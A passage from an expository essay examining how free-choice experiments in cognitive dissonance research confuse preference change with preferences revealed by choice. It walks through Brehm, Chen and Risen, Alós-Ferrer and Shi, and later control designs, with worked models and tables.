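The 223 cases have a different problem because Holden counted only the sets in which the child also had a clear preference between B and C. Leaving out the near-ties raises the baseline. If liking follows a bell curve and a quarter of pairs are near-ties, as they were at the first choice here, children who made no mistakes would take C about 76 per cent of the time. The observed figure was 64.6 per cent, so the children must have made some noisy choices or been somewhat drawn to the sticker they had just turned down. Asking first is a good way to show that ties in the ratings aren't real ties, but it doesn't show what the children would have done if choosing had no effect.

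### Choosing without looking

Egan, Bloom and Santos (2010) answered Chen in *Choice-induced preferences in the absence of choice* by having children choose toys without seeing them, since a choice can't reveal a preference if the chooser doesn't know what she is choosing. They showed 96 four-year-olds three toys that differed only in colour, then hid two of them in one stocking and the third in another. Half the children reached into the first stocking and picked a toy without looking. For the other half, the experimenter pulled one toy towards the opening and told the child to take that one. Each child then chose a toy from either stocking, again without looking.

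After picking blindly, 32 of 48 children (67 per cent) went to the second stocking for their next toy, compared with 17 of 48 (35 per cent) in the control condition. Stable preferences would also produce 67 per cent in the original experiment, but they would produce 50 per cent here, because children who can't see the toys can't favour red over blue. Sagarin and Skowronski had recommended blind choice for this reason, and Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that a version with adults avoids the problem Chen and Risen identified.

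So the design avoids the objection, but it is less clear what the children came to dislike. They never found out which colour they had left behind, and the second choice was between two stockings. A child who had picked from one may simply have wanted to try the other. A taste for variety can't fully explain the result, because the control children had also taken a toy from the first stocking and most of them went back to it. But nearly half of the gap between the groups comes from the control children's preference for the toy they hadn't been given. As with the monkeys in 2007, being denied a choice seems to have had its own effect.

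The seven monkeys in the 2010 study did see the sweets, but the experimenters secretly decided which one they got. An experimenter appeared to bury two Skittles of different colours in a box of wood shavings but kept one hidden, so the monkey could find only the other. She then pretended to take the missing Skittle out of the box. Afterwards, the monkeys chose a third colour over the "rejected" one 60 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent in the control condition.

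The monkey's preferences couldn't affect which Skittle it found, so the baseline is again 50 per cent. The statistical evidence is weak, though. Egan and colleagues report p-values of 0.055 for the comparison with chance and 0.03 for the comparison between conditions, which match one-tailed tests. Two-tailed tests, which they used for the children in 2007, would give about 0.11 and 0.07. We also have to assume that a monkey that digs up one Skittle believes it has rejected the other.

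### Infants

*When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* describes seven experiments with 189 infants too young to speak. It reports that the infants avoided what they hadn't chosen, and that neither attraction to novelty nor their existing attitudes to the options explained this. Existing attitudes do need to be ruled out, but showing that infants as a group like all the options equally isn't enough, because each infant could have a strong preference while the group splits evenly. The first choice has to be one that the infant's own preference couldn't have influenced.

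The seven experiments averaged 27 infants each. If every infant makes one test choice, the margin of error for a group of that size is about 19 percentage points, too wide to distinguish a baseline of 50 per cent from one of 67. The case that choosing changes what infants like therefore depends more on the experiments in which prior preference could not have affected the result, and on the pattern across all seven, than on any single percentage.

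## How did the same error enter experiments that ask people to rate, choose and rate again?

In the experiments with children and monkeys, researchers wrongly expected an even split between B and C. Researchers made the same mistake in experiments where adults rated items, chose between them and rated them again. They expected the spread to average zero if choosing had no effect, even though the choice had already revealed something about what each person liked. The mistake is harder to notice with ratings, and it lasted for half a century.

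### What Brehm found

Festinger thought of dissonance as a drive, like hunger. In a popular article, *Cognitive Dissonance*, he says dissonance makes people change their opinions or behaviour, just as hunger makes them eat. The theory therefore predicts that ratings of the two options will move apart after a choice, and will move further apart if people liked the rejected option nearly as much as the chosen one.

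Brehm tested both predictions. Some students chose between two articles they had rated about a point apart on his eight-point scale, and others between articles two or three points apart. After he corrected for regression to the mean, the spread was 0.92 for the close pairs and 0.62 for the wider ones. Other students also read a made-up report on each article's good and bad points before rating it again. Their spreads were 0.79 for the close pairs and 0.11 for the wider ones. The difference between close and wide pairs was statistically significant only among these students.

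Another 30 students were given an article instead of choosing one. After Brehm corrected for regression, their ratings of the gift hadn't risen, so he concluded that owning something doesn't make people like it more. This comparison addresses ownership, but it doesn't isolate the effect of choosing. Brehm picked each gift based on the student's first rating of it, so the gift gave no new information about the student's preferences, whereas the other students' own choices did. Ratings of the chosen articles should therefore have risen relative to ratings of the gifts even if choosing changed nobody's mind.

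Lee and Holyoak still call the spread highly robust, and critics of the experiment find it as reliably as its defenders do. The critics and defenders disagree about what causes it.

### Two calculations that sort people by preference

The simpler way to analyse a free-choice experiment is to calculate each person's spread, which is the rise in her rating of the item she chose plus the fall in her rating of the item she rejected, and compare the average with zero. Because the formula depends on which item she chose, her preferences help determine which formula the experimenter applies to her.

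In the same bell-curve model, people rate two posters a point apart and their preferences never change. The 69 per cent who choose the higher-rated poster truly prefer it by an average of 0.75 of a point. Their second ratings should differ by the same amount, so the chosen poster's lead shrinks from 1 to 0.75, a spread of −0.25. The other 31 per cent choose the lower-rated poster and truly prefer it by an average of 0.07. In their ratings, it should move from a point behind to 0.07 ahead, a spread of 1.07. The average spread over everyone is 0.16, although the experimenter expects zero.

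Many experiments also have a control group that rates twice without choosing. Because this group has no chosen option, experimenters measure how much the gap grows between the option first rated higher and the one first rated lower. If someone in the other group chose the option she had rated lower, this measure counts a shift toward her choice as negative. Experimenters, including Brehm, usually deal with this by dropping such people and comparing the rest with the whole control group.

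But the control group contains people who would have reversed if someone had asked them to choose, and the experimenter can't drop them because he doesn't know who they are. In the same model, the people who remain in the choice group still have a spread of −0.25. In the control group, regression to the mean shrinks the expected gap from 1 to 0.5, a spread of −0.5. The experimenter concludes that choosing added 0.25 of a point to the spread, but the whole difference comes from dropping the people in the choice group who reversed.

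These figures depend on the initial gap, but Chen and Risen offered a theorem that stable preferences always produce a positive spread. Alós-Ferrer and Shi show that the theorem is incorrect as stated, but the experiments below don't depend on it.

### The students Brehm left out

Reversals, in which people choose the item they rated lower, are common enough to matter. Chen and Risen put the average rate at 25 per cent. They give 21 per cent for Brehm's experiment, where 48 of 225 students made such a choice. But 30 of the 225 received gifts and made no choice, so the rate among those who did choose was also about 25 per cent.

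Brehm defended the omission in a footnote. He reported that the 48 students' ratings had, if anything, moved in the direction that reduces dissonance, towards the article each student had chosen. He took this as a sign that leaving them out hadn't produced his result. But stable preferences measured by noisy ratings would produce the same movement. And because these students had chosen the article they first rated lower, their ratings moved away from the one they had rated higher, so including them in the comparison with a control group would have reduced the spread.

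We can roughly estimate the most that leaving out the students who reversed could explain. Brehm reports a correlation of 0.95 between first and second ratings of articles outside the choice when students had read no report on them. He doesn't say how widely the ratings varied, but if their standard deviation was 2 points, the difference between two articles would typically move by about 0.9 of a point between ratings, apart from regression to the mean. If the students who reversed were exactly the quarter whose ratings were about to move furthest against the higher-rated article, dropping them would have raised the average of the others by just under 0.4 of a point. If every reversal happened in a close pair, the most it could have raised the average for those pairs would be about 0.66.

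Brehm's 0.92 is above both limits, and real choices don't sort people nearly so well. His omission probably doesn't account for the whole spread among students who read no report on their two articles. This check is rough because the 0.92 is an average over 27 students. Articles in the middle of a student's range might also have been the hardest to judge, so their ratings may have been less stable than the correlation suggests.

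Other psychologists had complained about dropping people. Selinger and Tapp date the first mathematical challenge to 2010, but Chen and Risen credit Chapanis and Chapanis in 1964 and East in 1973 with earlier statistical objections. Chen and Risen thought those objections had faded for lack of data, so they ran two experiments.

### Moving the choice to the end

Nobody knew what members of the old control group would have chosen. Chen and Risen solved this problem by asking control participants for their choices after the second ranking.

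In their first study, 80 University of Chicago students ranked fifteen postcard-sized art prints by how much they would like to own them. They then chose between six pairs of prints, ranked the original fifteen again, and chose between six more pairs. The experimenter told them to choose carefully because they would take home one of their choices as a full-sized poster.

Every student chose between the prints that he or she had first ranked 7th and 9th. Chen and Risen randomly assigned half of the students to make this critical choice before the second ranking and half to make it afterwards. The other pairs consisted of prints that weren't among the fifteen.

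Students who chose after both ratings form a rate-rate-choose control. Because students were assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same mix of people who favour the 7th print and people who favour the 9th. The experimenters knew everyone's choice, so they could calculate every spread in the same way and didn't have to drop anyone. If choices only reveal preferences, their timing shouldn't matter and the two groups should have equal spreads, but if choosing also changes preferences, the group that chose between the ratings should have a larger spread.

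| Average spread, in ranks | Chose before second ranking | Chose after second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, everyone | 2.20 (40 people) | 1.75 (40 people) |
| Study 1, took the 7th print | 1.36 (28) | 1.14 (29) |
| Study 1, took the 9th print | 4.17 (12) | 3.36 (11) |
| Study 2, everyone | 1.94 (50) | 0.94 (50) |
| Study 2, took the 7th print | 1.31 (39) | 0.61 (38) |
| Study 2, took the 9th print | 4.18 (11) | 2.00 (12) |

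In Study 1, students who had not yet made the critical choice had a spread of 1.75 ranks, significantly above zero (p < .001). Those who chose first had a spread of 2.20, which was not significantly different (p > .50).

The 1.75 can't be a reaction to the choice. It can't be preparation for it either, because the students didn't know which two of the fifteen prints they would have to choose between. Chen and Risen also considered whether the first ranking itself might have caused dissonance by making students feel they had to justify putting one print above the other. If so, the 7th print should have risen and the 9th fallen whatever the student chose later. But among students who later chose the 9th, the two prints moved 3.36 ranks in the opposite direction.

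This is strong evidence that the old experiments would find a spread even if choosing had no effect, but much weaker evidence that choosing had no effect here. The difference of 0.45 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.9 to 1.8, so choosing could have added almost two ranks. There was also reason to expect little dissonance, because each student made twelve choices but received only one poster, which left only an 8 per cent chance of receiving the print from any particular pair.

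### A choice that counted

The design of Study 2 made dissonance more likely. One hundred students made only one choice before the second ranking and one after it, and they knew they would receive the print they picked. One group chose first between the 7th- and 9th-ranked prints, and later between a Monet and a Van Gogh from outside the set. The control group made these choices in the opposite order, so both groups made a real decision before ranking the prints again.

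The control group again had a positive spread, 0.94 ranks (p = .02). The spread among students who had already chosen was about twice as large, 1.94 ranks, but the difference between the groups was not quite significant at the usual threshold (p = .06), with a confidence interval from just below zero to about 2 ranks. Averaging the two studies, weighted toward the more precise one, gives an effect of about 0.8 ranks, again with an interval that barely includes zero.

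So choosing may well have changed what these students liked. On the raw figures, the preferences revealed by the choice account for about 80 per cent of the spread in Study 1 and half of it in Study 2. Chen and Risen leave open whether a model of people's choices needs an extra term for dissonance, for learning from one's own behaviour, or for preferences that drift.

### Is the control group a fair comparison?

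Having people choose after the second ranking keeps the choice from affecting that ranking, but it might also change what they choose. Someone who has just ranked the Monet above the Kandinsky for a second time may choose the Monet to be consistent. Her choice would then repeat any error in her second ranking, and the control group's spread would be too large.

Chen and Risen looked for signs of this in Study 1. Choices contradicted the second ranking for 4 of the 40 students in the control group and 5 of the 40 who chose first. They contradicted the first ranking for 11 students in the control group and 12 of those who chose first. Chen and Risen concluded that ranking twice hadn't affected the choice.

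These counts are reassuring but not conclusive. In the group that chose first, dissonance should reduce contradictions between the choice and the second ranking, because people would adjust the ranking to fit. In the control group, a wish to be consistent would reduce them too. We should therefore see similar counts if neither effect occurred, or if both did. Chen and Risen say in a footnote that a proper test would compare how well each ranking predicts the choice in each group, and would need a more detailed model of how people choose.

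The control also relies on errors behaving the same way throughout the session. If people rank more carefully at the end than at the start, or carry a passing mood from one step to the next, moving the choice changes what it reveals about their preferences. Random assignment balances the people in each group, but it doesn't fix this problem because the groups still do the tasks in different orders.

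### How Study 1 would have looked in the old analysis

If Chen and Risen had never asked the control group to choose, they could have compared the spread of 2.20 with zero and reported a highly significant effect. Or they could have followed Brehm by dropping the 12 students who chose first and reversed, then comparing the remaining 28 with all 40 in the control group.

In this second analysis, the 7th print gained 1.36 ranks on the 9th among the 28 students and lost 0.10 in the control group. The difference was significant (p = .046), so a researcher using the standard method would have reported that choosing changed people's preferences.

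Leaving out students who took the 9th print accounts for most of the difference in the old analysis. Among control students who later took the 7th print, that print had gained 1.14 ranks on the 9th before they chose. With the 11 who later took the 9th included, the control figure is −0.10, so leaving them out raises it by 1.24 ranks. The whole difference is 1.46 ranks, so only 0.22 could be due to choosing.

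In Study 2, the old analysis would have found a difference of 1.33 ranks, with a p-value of about .02 by the same test. Excluding people accounts for 0.63 ranks of this, slightly less than half. A researcher who had only the old analysis would have found the two studies about equally convincing, and could not have known that most of the effect in Study 1 came from the exclusions.

### Findings that used the spread as a measure

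Psychologists had used the spread to find out when dissonance is strong and who experiences it. The first such test was Brehm's comparison of close and distant pairs. It can't show whether dissonance caused the larger spread for close pairs, because a choice between close options also reveals more about preferences. Chen and Risen suggest checking this by asking people to choose between close or distant options only after the second ranking. If the spread is still larger for close options, dissonance can't be the reason.

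Noise can also reproduce finer details of what dissonance theory predicts. In Izuma and Murayama's simulation of people with fixed preferences, the ratings of two attractive items spread apart mostly because the rejected item's rating fell, while those of two unattractive items did so mostly because the chosen item's rating rose. Dissonance theory predicts this pattern because turning down something good or accepting something bad should be most uncomfortable, but regression to the mean is enough to explain it. Two high ratings both tend to fall, and sorting the items by choice offsets this fall for the chosen item and adds to it for the rejected one.

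The same doubt applies to an accidental feature of Brehm's experiment, in which thirty students chose between similar articles, such as a toaster and a coffee-maker. When the two ratings were close, only 27 per cent of these students moved their ratings towards their choice, compared with 59 per cent of those who chose between dissimilar articles. Brehm argued that similar articles share most of their good points, so turning one down causes little dissonance even if the choice is hard. But a student who likes toasters probably likes coffee-makers as well, so the true difference in her liking is usually small and her choice is weak evidence about it. The sample is also small, since the 27 per cent is three students out of 11.

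A more influential 2001 study by Matthew Lieberman and colleagues found a spread in patients with amnesia, which suggested that people can reduce dissonance without remembering what they chose. Nobody chose between the prints in the study's comparison set, and the team assumed that a patient who reversed in the main set would have reversed in that set too. Chen and Risen argue that a reversal reflects how someone feels about two particular prints, not a general tendency to reverse. They add that people in their own control group also had no memory of choosing, because they had not yet chosen, and still showed a spread.

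Differences between groups are harder to explain as noise. Several studies found a smaller spread among Japanese than among Western participants after a personal choice, and others found a smaller spread in people who had first affirmed their own values. Chen and Risen concede that stable preferences don't obviously predict either result. Such preferences could still produce these differences if one group ranks more consistently or chooses for reasons other than personal taste. Researchers can partly check this in existing data by comparing how often each group chooses the item it ranked lower and how closely its two rankings agree. If the groups match on both, noise is a less plausible explanation.

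Researchers kept using the older method after the critique. Izuma and Murayama list about a dozen behavioural and brain-imaging studies that did not address the critique.

### Experiments in which everyone makes the same choice

The error doesn't undermine the rest of dissonance research. Selinger and Tapp describe two other kinds of experiment without it. Festinger and Carlsmith ran the first experiment of one kind, in which students spent time turning pegs on a board and then told another student that this boring task had been interesting. Those who received $1 for the lie generally came to believe it, while those who received $20 did not. In the other kind, which Aronson and Mills introduced, people went through a severe or a mild initiation to join a group that turned out to be dull. Those who had the severe initiation liked the group more.

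The participants seemed to have a choice, but practically all of them agreed. Chen and Risen explain that when everyone agrees, their agreement doesn't reveal differences in their preferences, and the experimenter doesn't have to exclude anyone. The groups differ only in the payment or the initiation, which the experimenter controls.

In Aronson and Mills's experiment, one person refused the severe initiation, which is too few to produce their result. If a quarter had refused, those who stayed would have been unusually keen to join. They would have liked the group more than people given the mild initiation did, even if the initiation had changed nothing. In Brehm's experiment, 48 students took the article they had rated lower.

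## Does the error always make preferences seem to move towards the choice?

The positive spreads in the control groups show that the error is real. Chen and Risen also offered a theorem stating that if preferences are stable, the expected spread is positive for any initial gap between the two options. The theorem is false, but how much this matters depends on which pairs an experimenter uses. If it were true, half a century of positive spreads would be what we should expect from people who never changed their minds.

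### The theorem and its proof

Write u_i and u_j for a person's true preferences for two options. The theorem has three assumptions.

1. Ratings are unbiased: E[rating of i | u_i] = u_i, where E[ | ] means the average of the first thing given the second.
2. People choose what they prefer more often than not: P(takes i | u_i > u_j) > 1/2.
3. Ratings are informative but imperfect: 1/2 < P(u_i > u_j | i is rated above j) < 1.

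Chen and Risen checked these assumptions against their first study. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.86 in the control group, and 57 of the 80 students chose the print they had ranked higher. These results support the idea that preferences guide both rankings and choices.

The third assumption is harder to test, because two rankings can also differ when people report their preferences perfectly but those preferences drift. In that case, the first ranking would not improve a prediction of the choice based on the second. Chen and Risen thought their control group ruled this out. Of the 36 students whose choice agreed with their second ranking, 28 took the print they had first ranked 7th. Of the four whose choice disagreed with it, only one did (p = .025).

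But most students still ranked that print higher the second time, so most of those who followed their second ranking would have taken it anyway. We need to know whether students contradicted their second ranking more often when their first had disagreed with it. The same counts show little difference. One student in nine did so when the rankings conflicted, and three in 31 did when they agreed. This test doesn't separate noise from drift, though few people would doubt that rankings are noisy.

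The proof starts with a pair whose initial gap is D. Call the option rated higher i and the other j, and let g be the second rating of i minus the second rating of j. The spread is g − D for someone who takes i and D − g for someone who takes j, so

expected spread = P(takes i) × (E[g | takes i] − D) + P(takes j) × (D − E[g | takes j])

Chen and Risen then reason as follows.

1. Preferences are stable and ratings are unbiased, so the average second gap equals the first: E[g] = D.
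2. People who take i tend to like it more, relative to j, than people who take j do. Therefore E[g | takes i] > E[g | takes j].
3. E[g] is a weighted average of those two quantities, so D lies between them.
4. Both brackets in the formula are therefore positive, and so is the expected spread.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi trace the mistake to the first step, which confuses the average rating for a known true preference with the average true preference for a known rating. These two averages differed for the patients who took the quality-of-life questionnaire. The experimenter picks a pair because its ratings are D apart, and noise has usually widened that gap, so the second gap is smaller on average.

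Half of the proof still holds after this correction. If the average second gap is D − R, where R is the shrinkage, people who take j have an average second gap below D − R. That is also below D, so their expected spread is still positive. People who take i, usually the majority, have an average second gap above D − R, but it may still be below D, so their expected spread can be negative.

Chen and Risen acknowledge in a note that the first step isn't exactly true if ratings regress to the mean, but say that regression should be minimal for items of average appeal. They were probably right about the pair they used. With a correlation of 0.86, a gap of two ranks should shrink to about 1.7. In the two control groups it shrank by 0.10 and 0.02 of a rank, although the margin of error for the two together is about 0.6. However, the theorem makes no exception for wide gaps.

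### A model that breaks the theorem

Alós-Ferrer and Shi disproved the theorem with a case that meets all three assumptions but has a negative spread. The first option has a true value of 1, 2 or 3, with equal probability, and the second has a true value of 2, 3 or 4. A rating is one point too high with probability β, one point too low with probability β, and otherwise correct. The person takes the option she likes less with probability ε, and tosses a fair coin if she likes both equally.

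Suppose she rates the second option two points above the first. There are only four pairs of ratings that she could have given. With β at 0.2 and ε at 0.1, they work out like this:

| First ratings | Share of cases | Average second gap | Expected spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 8% | 1.25 | −0.60 |
| 1 and 3 | 42% | 1.75 | −0.12 |
| 2 and 4 | 42% | 1.75 | −0.12 |
| 3 and 5 | 8% | 1.25 | −0.60 |
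| All | 100% | 1.67 | −0.20 |

The spread is negative in every row, and Alós-Ferrer and Shi prove that this holds for any β below 1/4 and any ε below 1/2.

This happens because neither rating can be off by more than a point, so an option rated two points higher is always at least as good as the other. Anyone who chooses the lower-rated option has therefore made a mistake or chosen at random between equally good options. She can't have preferred it all along. Regression to the mean still shrinks the gap between the ratings. The 88 per cent who choose the higher-rated option have an average spread of −0.30. The 12 per cent who choose the lower-rated one average +0.57, but there are too few of them to offset this.

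To address the objection that the second option started with an advantage, Alós-Ferrer and Shi give another example in which both true values come from {1, 2, 3}. With the same amounts of noise, the expected spread at a gap of two is −0.37. They also simulated experiments with 80 options, 40 participants and ratings from 1 to 19. The spread was positive for small gaps and negative for gaps of two points or more, and two points is still fairly close on a 19-point scale.

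### Tied ratings

The theorem does hold when D is zero, and Alós-Ferrer and Shi supply a proof. Suppose a woman gives the Monet and the Kandinsky the same rating but really likes the Monet more. Her second ratings will favour the Monet on average, by the true difference, whichever poster she takes. If she takes the Monet, this difference counts as positive spread. If she takes the Kandinsky by mistake, the same difference counts as negative spread. She is more likely to choose correctly than not, so the positive cases outweigh the negative ones. In symbols,

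expected spread = p_i × E_i × Q_i + p_j × E_j × Q_j

Here p_i is the probability that she truly prefers i although she rated both the same, E_i is how much more she likes i on average when she prefers it, and Q_i is her chance of choosing correctly minus her chance of choosing wrongly. The terms with j are defined the same way for the opposite preference. If she truly likes both equally, the expected spread is zero.

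The proof uses the first two assumptions. Instead of the third, it needs only that equal ratings don't always mean equal liking, and that the errors in the ratings and the choice are independent. It works because tied pairs have no initial gap in ratings that could shrink. So any experiment that uses only tied pairs will find a positive spread on average, even if choosing has no effect.

If the noise has no sudden jumps, the spread must also be positive for gaps slightly above zero. How far above zero this holds depends on the scale and the noise. Rankings don't allow ties, so the proof doesn't directly apply to experiments that use rankings.

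### Where the sign changes

The bell-curve model shows how the two influences trade off. If we weight the updated estimates for people who follow their ratings and people who reverse by how common each group is, we get

expected spread = (2Φ(z) − 1)(m − d) + 2(v/s)φ(z)

As before, d is the initial gap, m is the true difference we expect from the ratings alone, and Φ(z) is the chance that she takes the higher-rated poster. The first part is regression to the mean. It is negative when d is above zero, because m is smaller than d. The second part comes from what the choice reveals, and it is always positive. With the same noise levels as before, the formula gives:

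| Initial gap d | Part due to regression | Part due to the choice | Expected spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | −0.19 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 2 | −0.68 | 0.24 | −0.44 |
| 3 | −1.30 | 0.13 | −1.17 |

As the gap widens, regression takes more off it and the choice reveals less. The sign changes at a gap of about 1.3 points.

So an experimenter who compares the spread with zero can be wrong in either direction. With tied posters, she will find an effect of choosing that isn't there. With posters two points apart, a real effect of 0.3 would leave her with an average spread of −0.14, and she might conclude that choosing does nothing or even moves preferences away from the choice. Alós-Ferrer and Shi warn that failing to find a positive spread doesn't show that preferences stayed the same.

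### Does a control group rescue the theorem?

In an appendix, Chen and Risen allow for regression and prove that the spread is greater than the change in the gap in a control group that rates twice and never chooses. This replaces their claim that the spread is above zero. They compare the two groups because regression affects both.

We can see when this is true by comparing how the two groups are scored. Someone who takes the higher-rated option gets the same score in either group. Someone who would reverse gets D − g in the group that chooses and g − D in the control group, so the difference is twice D − g. Therefore

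spread with choice − change in control group = 2 × P(reversal) × (D − E[g | reversal])

The revised claim holds whenever people who reverse have a second gap smaller than D on average. It holds in the counterexample at a gap of two, where the spread is −0.20 and the change in a control group would be −0.33. In the bell-curve model at the same gap, the figures are −0.44 and −1.00.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi found an exception using tied ratings for the same two options, with true values of 1 to 3 and 2 to 4. The second option is a point better on average, so if someone rates the two equally, noise has probably hidden a difference. When β is 0.2, regression should widen the gap in a control group's second ratings from zero to 0.33 in the second option's favour. If people also choose wrongly 30 per cent of the time, the spread in the group that chooses is 0.23, less than the change in the control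 group.

Chen and Risen defined D as greater than zero, but the same thing can happen with a positive gap. Suppose that before a woman rates anything, we expect her to like the Monet three points more, and she then rates it only one point higher. If the choice noise has a variance of 4 and the other variances stay at 1, the expected spread is 0.77 and the control group's gap grows by 1.00.

This can happen only if we have a reason to expect a bigger difference than the ratings show and the choices are fairly noisy. There is usually no such reason when an experimenter picks each person's pair purely by rank and pools many people and items. The revised claim is therefore a reasonable guide to the usual experiment, though there can be exceptions.

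### The spreads over all pairs add up to zero

Selinger and Tapp found a general limit on how often the spread can be positive. Suppose the experimenter decides before the first ranking that everyone will choose between the toaster and the hairdryer. If preferences are stable, the two rankings are independent draws from the same set of probabilities, so any pair of rankings is as likely as the same pair in reverse order. Reversing the order changes the sign of the spread, because an object that rose now falls. Positive and negative spreads of the same size are therefore equally likely, and the expected spread is zero.

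Most experimenters pick positions instead, such as 7th and 9th. Picking two positions at random from someone's ranking amounts to picking two objects at random, so the expected spread is zero for a random pair of positions too. The expected spreads for all pairs of positions therefore add up to zero, so they can't all be positive unless preferences change.

Selinger and Tapp calculated these spreads exactly for a simulated person with 12 objects. The simulated person starts each ranking from a fixed true order and repeatedly tosses a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time. After each head, they swap a randomly chosen pair of neighbouring objects, and they stop at the first tail, so they make four swaps on average. To choose between two objects, they produce another noisy ranking and take the higher one.

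| Positions in the first ranking | Expected spread, in ranks |
|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | 0.704 |
| 6 and 8 | 0.384 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.319 |
| 4 and 9 | 0.019 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.010 |
| 1 and 4 | −0.251 |
| 1 and 12 | −1.031 |

The spread is positive for 31 of the 66 pairs, none of them more than five places apart. It also depends on where the pair is in the ranking. Objects two places apart have a clearly positive spread in the middle of the ranking but almost none at the top, where the first object cannot rise any higher.

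In the bell-curve model, the average spread over randomly drawn pairs of posters is also zero. The positive spreads of pairs with a small initial gap cancel out the negative spreads of pairs with a large one.

However, experimenters mostly use close pairs rather than random ones, and in rankings they often take them from the middle, where stable preferences produce the most positive spread. Chen and Risen's control groups had spreads of 1.75 and 0.94 ranks, well above the 0.384 for the items ranked 6th and 8th of twelve. This suggests that real rankings are noisier than an average of four swaps.

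### Simulated people who seem to reduce dissonance

Izuma and Murayama simulated this in a typical experiment, with ten people and 80 items per person, and repeated the experiment 10,000 times. The true preferences never changed and had a standard deviation of two points. In the main runs, the noise in ratings and choices had half that standard deviation.

The simulated people seemed to behave as dissonance theory predicts. The spread was larger after hard choices, and attractive and unattractive pairs differed in the way described earlier. A researcher who found such a detailed pattern in real data might well take it as confirmation of the theory.

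With these noise levels, the bell-curve formula gives a spread of about 0.67 for tied items and 0.23 for items two points apart, and the spread turns negative only when the gap exceeds about 2.6 points. The formula ignores rounding and the ends of the ten-point scale, but it shows how much the turning point can move with the noise. The counterexample has a negative spread at two points because its ratings are so accurate, and noisier ratings can easily make that spread positive.

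Izuma and Murayama varied the noise and found that the size of the spread changes with it too, so we can't correct old results by subtracting a standard amount from each. The right amount depends on how carefully the people in each experiment rated and chose, and most of the old experiments didn't measure this.

### What should we make of the old experiments?

Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that the free-choice experiment is flawed, but think its results as a whole are still informative. They argue that if noise alone had produced those results, negative spreads should have been frequent. Experimenters found positive spreads for decades, so the most likely explanation is that choosing does change preferences, though the experiments often overestimated the effect and occasionally underestimated it. Alós-Ferrer and Shi acknowledge that journals may have failed to publish the negative results.

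Alós-Ferrer and Shi themselves note that experiments on dissonance typically use small gaps, which weakens this argument. Their proof and simulations predict a positive spread for tied or nearly tied pairs, so stable preferences would also produce a long run of positive results from such pairs. The counterexample shows that noise doesn't have to produce a positive spread, but the control groups suggest that it did in the experiments people actually ran.

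Positive spreads for distant pairs would be better evidence, since noise should make those negative. Brehm's figure for articles two or three points apart was 0.62, but he had corrected it for regression and left out the students who reversed. After those two steps, stable preferences give a positive figure at any gap (0.14 at a gap of two in the bell-curve model), so only the size of his result counts in favour of a real effect.

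Izuma and Murayama believe some of the old findings will hold up, but want researchers to re-establish them with better methods. The need is greatest for studies that rely on each person's or item's spread. From their earlier brain-imaging data, they estimate that differences in people's measured spreads explain only about 28 per cent of the variation in how much their preferences really changed. Brain activity that tracks the measured spread may therefore mostly reflect noise.

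They are less worried about experiments that randomly assign people to two conditions and compare the spreads. The bias should be the same in both conditions, as long as the treatment doesn't affect how noisily people rate or choose. Selinger and Tapp give more weight to such comparisons. They think it unlikely that all of the results can be explained without dissonance, and conclude that the old experiments provide at least some evidence for it.

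One of their examples is hard to explain by noise. In 1970, Brehm and Jones had people choose between two music albums, one of which came with free cinema tickets. Some people knew about the tickets before choosing, but not which album they came with, and others found out only afterwards. The spread was smaller among people who had known about the tickets and won them than in the other three groups.

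Knowing about the tickets could have distracted people from the music and made their choices less informative. But that would have reduced the spread just as much among those who knew and didn't win, because winners and losers chose under the same conditions. Unless the difference was due to chance, something after the choice must have caused it. Dissonance theory's explanation is that people who won a prize they knew they might get had less need to justify their choice.

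Another of their examples is easier to explain away. In an unpublished study by Steele, Hopp and Gonzales, people who valued science and wore a lab coat during the experiment had a smaller spread than people who valued business or wore no coat. The researchers thought the coat affirmed something these people cared about, so they felt less need to defend their choice. But a lab coat might also lead someone who values science to rank things more carefully, which could reduce the spread.

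## How can the effect of choosing be separated from what the choice reveals?

Reanalysing old experiments can only narrow the possible explanations, so after Chen and Risen's critique, psychologists and economists designed new ones. Experimenters can measure the spread that appears just because choices reveal preferences, and subtract it. Or they can arrange the choice so that it reveals nothing about preferences, so any change that follows must have another cause.

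### Asking for the choice later

Researchers can estimate the effect of choosing by subtracting the rating change found in a rate-rate-choose control, where people choose only after rating twice. Chen and Risen used a separate group of people for each order of tasks, but later researchers had each person make some choices before the second rating and others after it, so that each person served as their own comparison.

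Izuma, Matsumoto and colleagues (2010), in *Neural correlates of cognitive dissonance and choice-induced preference change*, did this in a brain scanner. They found that choosing changed people's ratings and activity in the striatum, a region that responds to reward. Brain activity is another noisy measure of preference, so it would also shift towards the choice even if preferences were fixed, and it needs the same control as ratings. The difference in ratings was fairly weak, and Izuma and Murayama note that it was significant only in a one-tailed test.

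In *Endogenous Formation of Preferences*, Voigt, Murawski and Bode (2017) suspected that ratings were the problem, because a rating costs nothing. They asked students who hadn't eaten for four hours to value snacks. One group rated how much they liked each snack, and another bid up to four Australian dollars, with real money for half of the snacks and hypothetical money for the rest.

For the real bids, a computer drew a random price at the end. If the student's bid was at least as high as the price, she bought the snack at that price. Otherwise, she kept her money. Her bid determined whether she bought the snack but not what she paid, so her best strategy was to bid exactly what it was worth to her.

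Students then chose between snacks they had valued about equally. They made half of these choices before valuing everything again and half afterwards.

| How students valued the snacks | Spread, choice before second valuation | Spread, choice after second valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Liking, from 1 to 8 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Hypothetical bids, in dollars | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Real bids, in dollars | 0.40 | 0.01 |

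Choosing had no detectable effect on liking, and a further experiment with 35 people gave the same result. But it added almost 40 cents to bids. When Voigt and colleagues tested real and hypothetical bids in separate groups of 33 people, the effect was clear for real bids but doubtful for hypothetical ones.

Both halves of this result are open to doubt. The two sets of liking ratings had a correlation of only 0.13, compared with 0.87 for real bids, so noise could easily have hidden an effect on liking. The control spread for bids is also surprisingly small. For nearly equal bids this reliable, the bell-curve model predicts a spread of perhaps 20 cents from stable preferences alone, if choices are about as noisy as bids. The students made their control choices at the end of the session, after 320 bids, and may have chosen carelessly. If so, those choices revealed less about their preferences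 than the earlier ones did, and subtracting the control removed too little.

### Three years later

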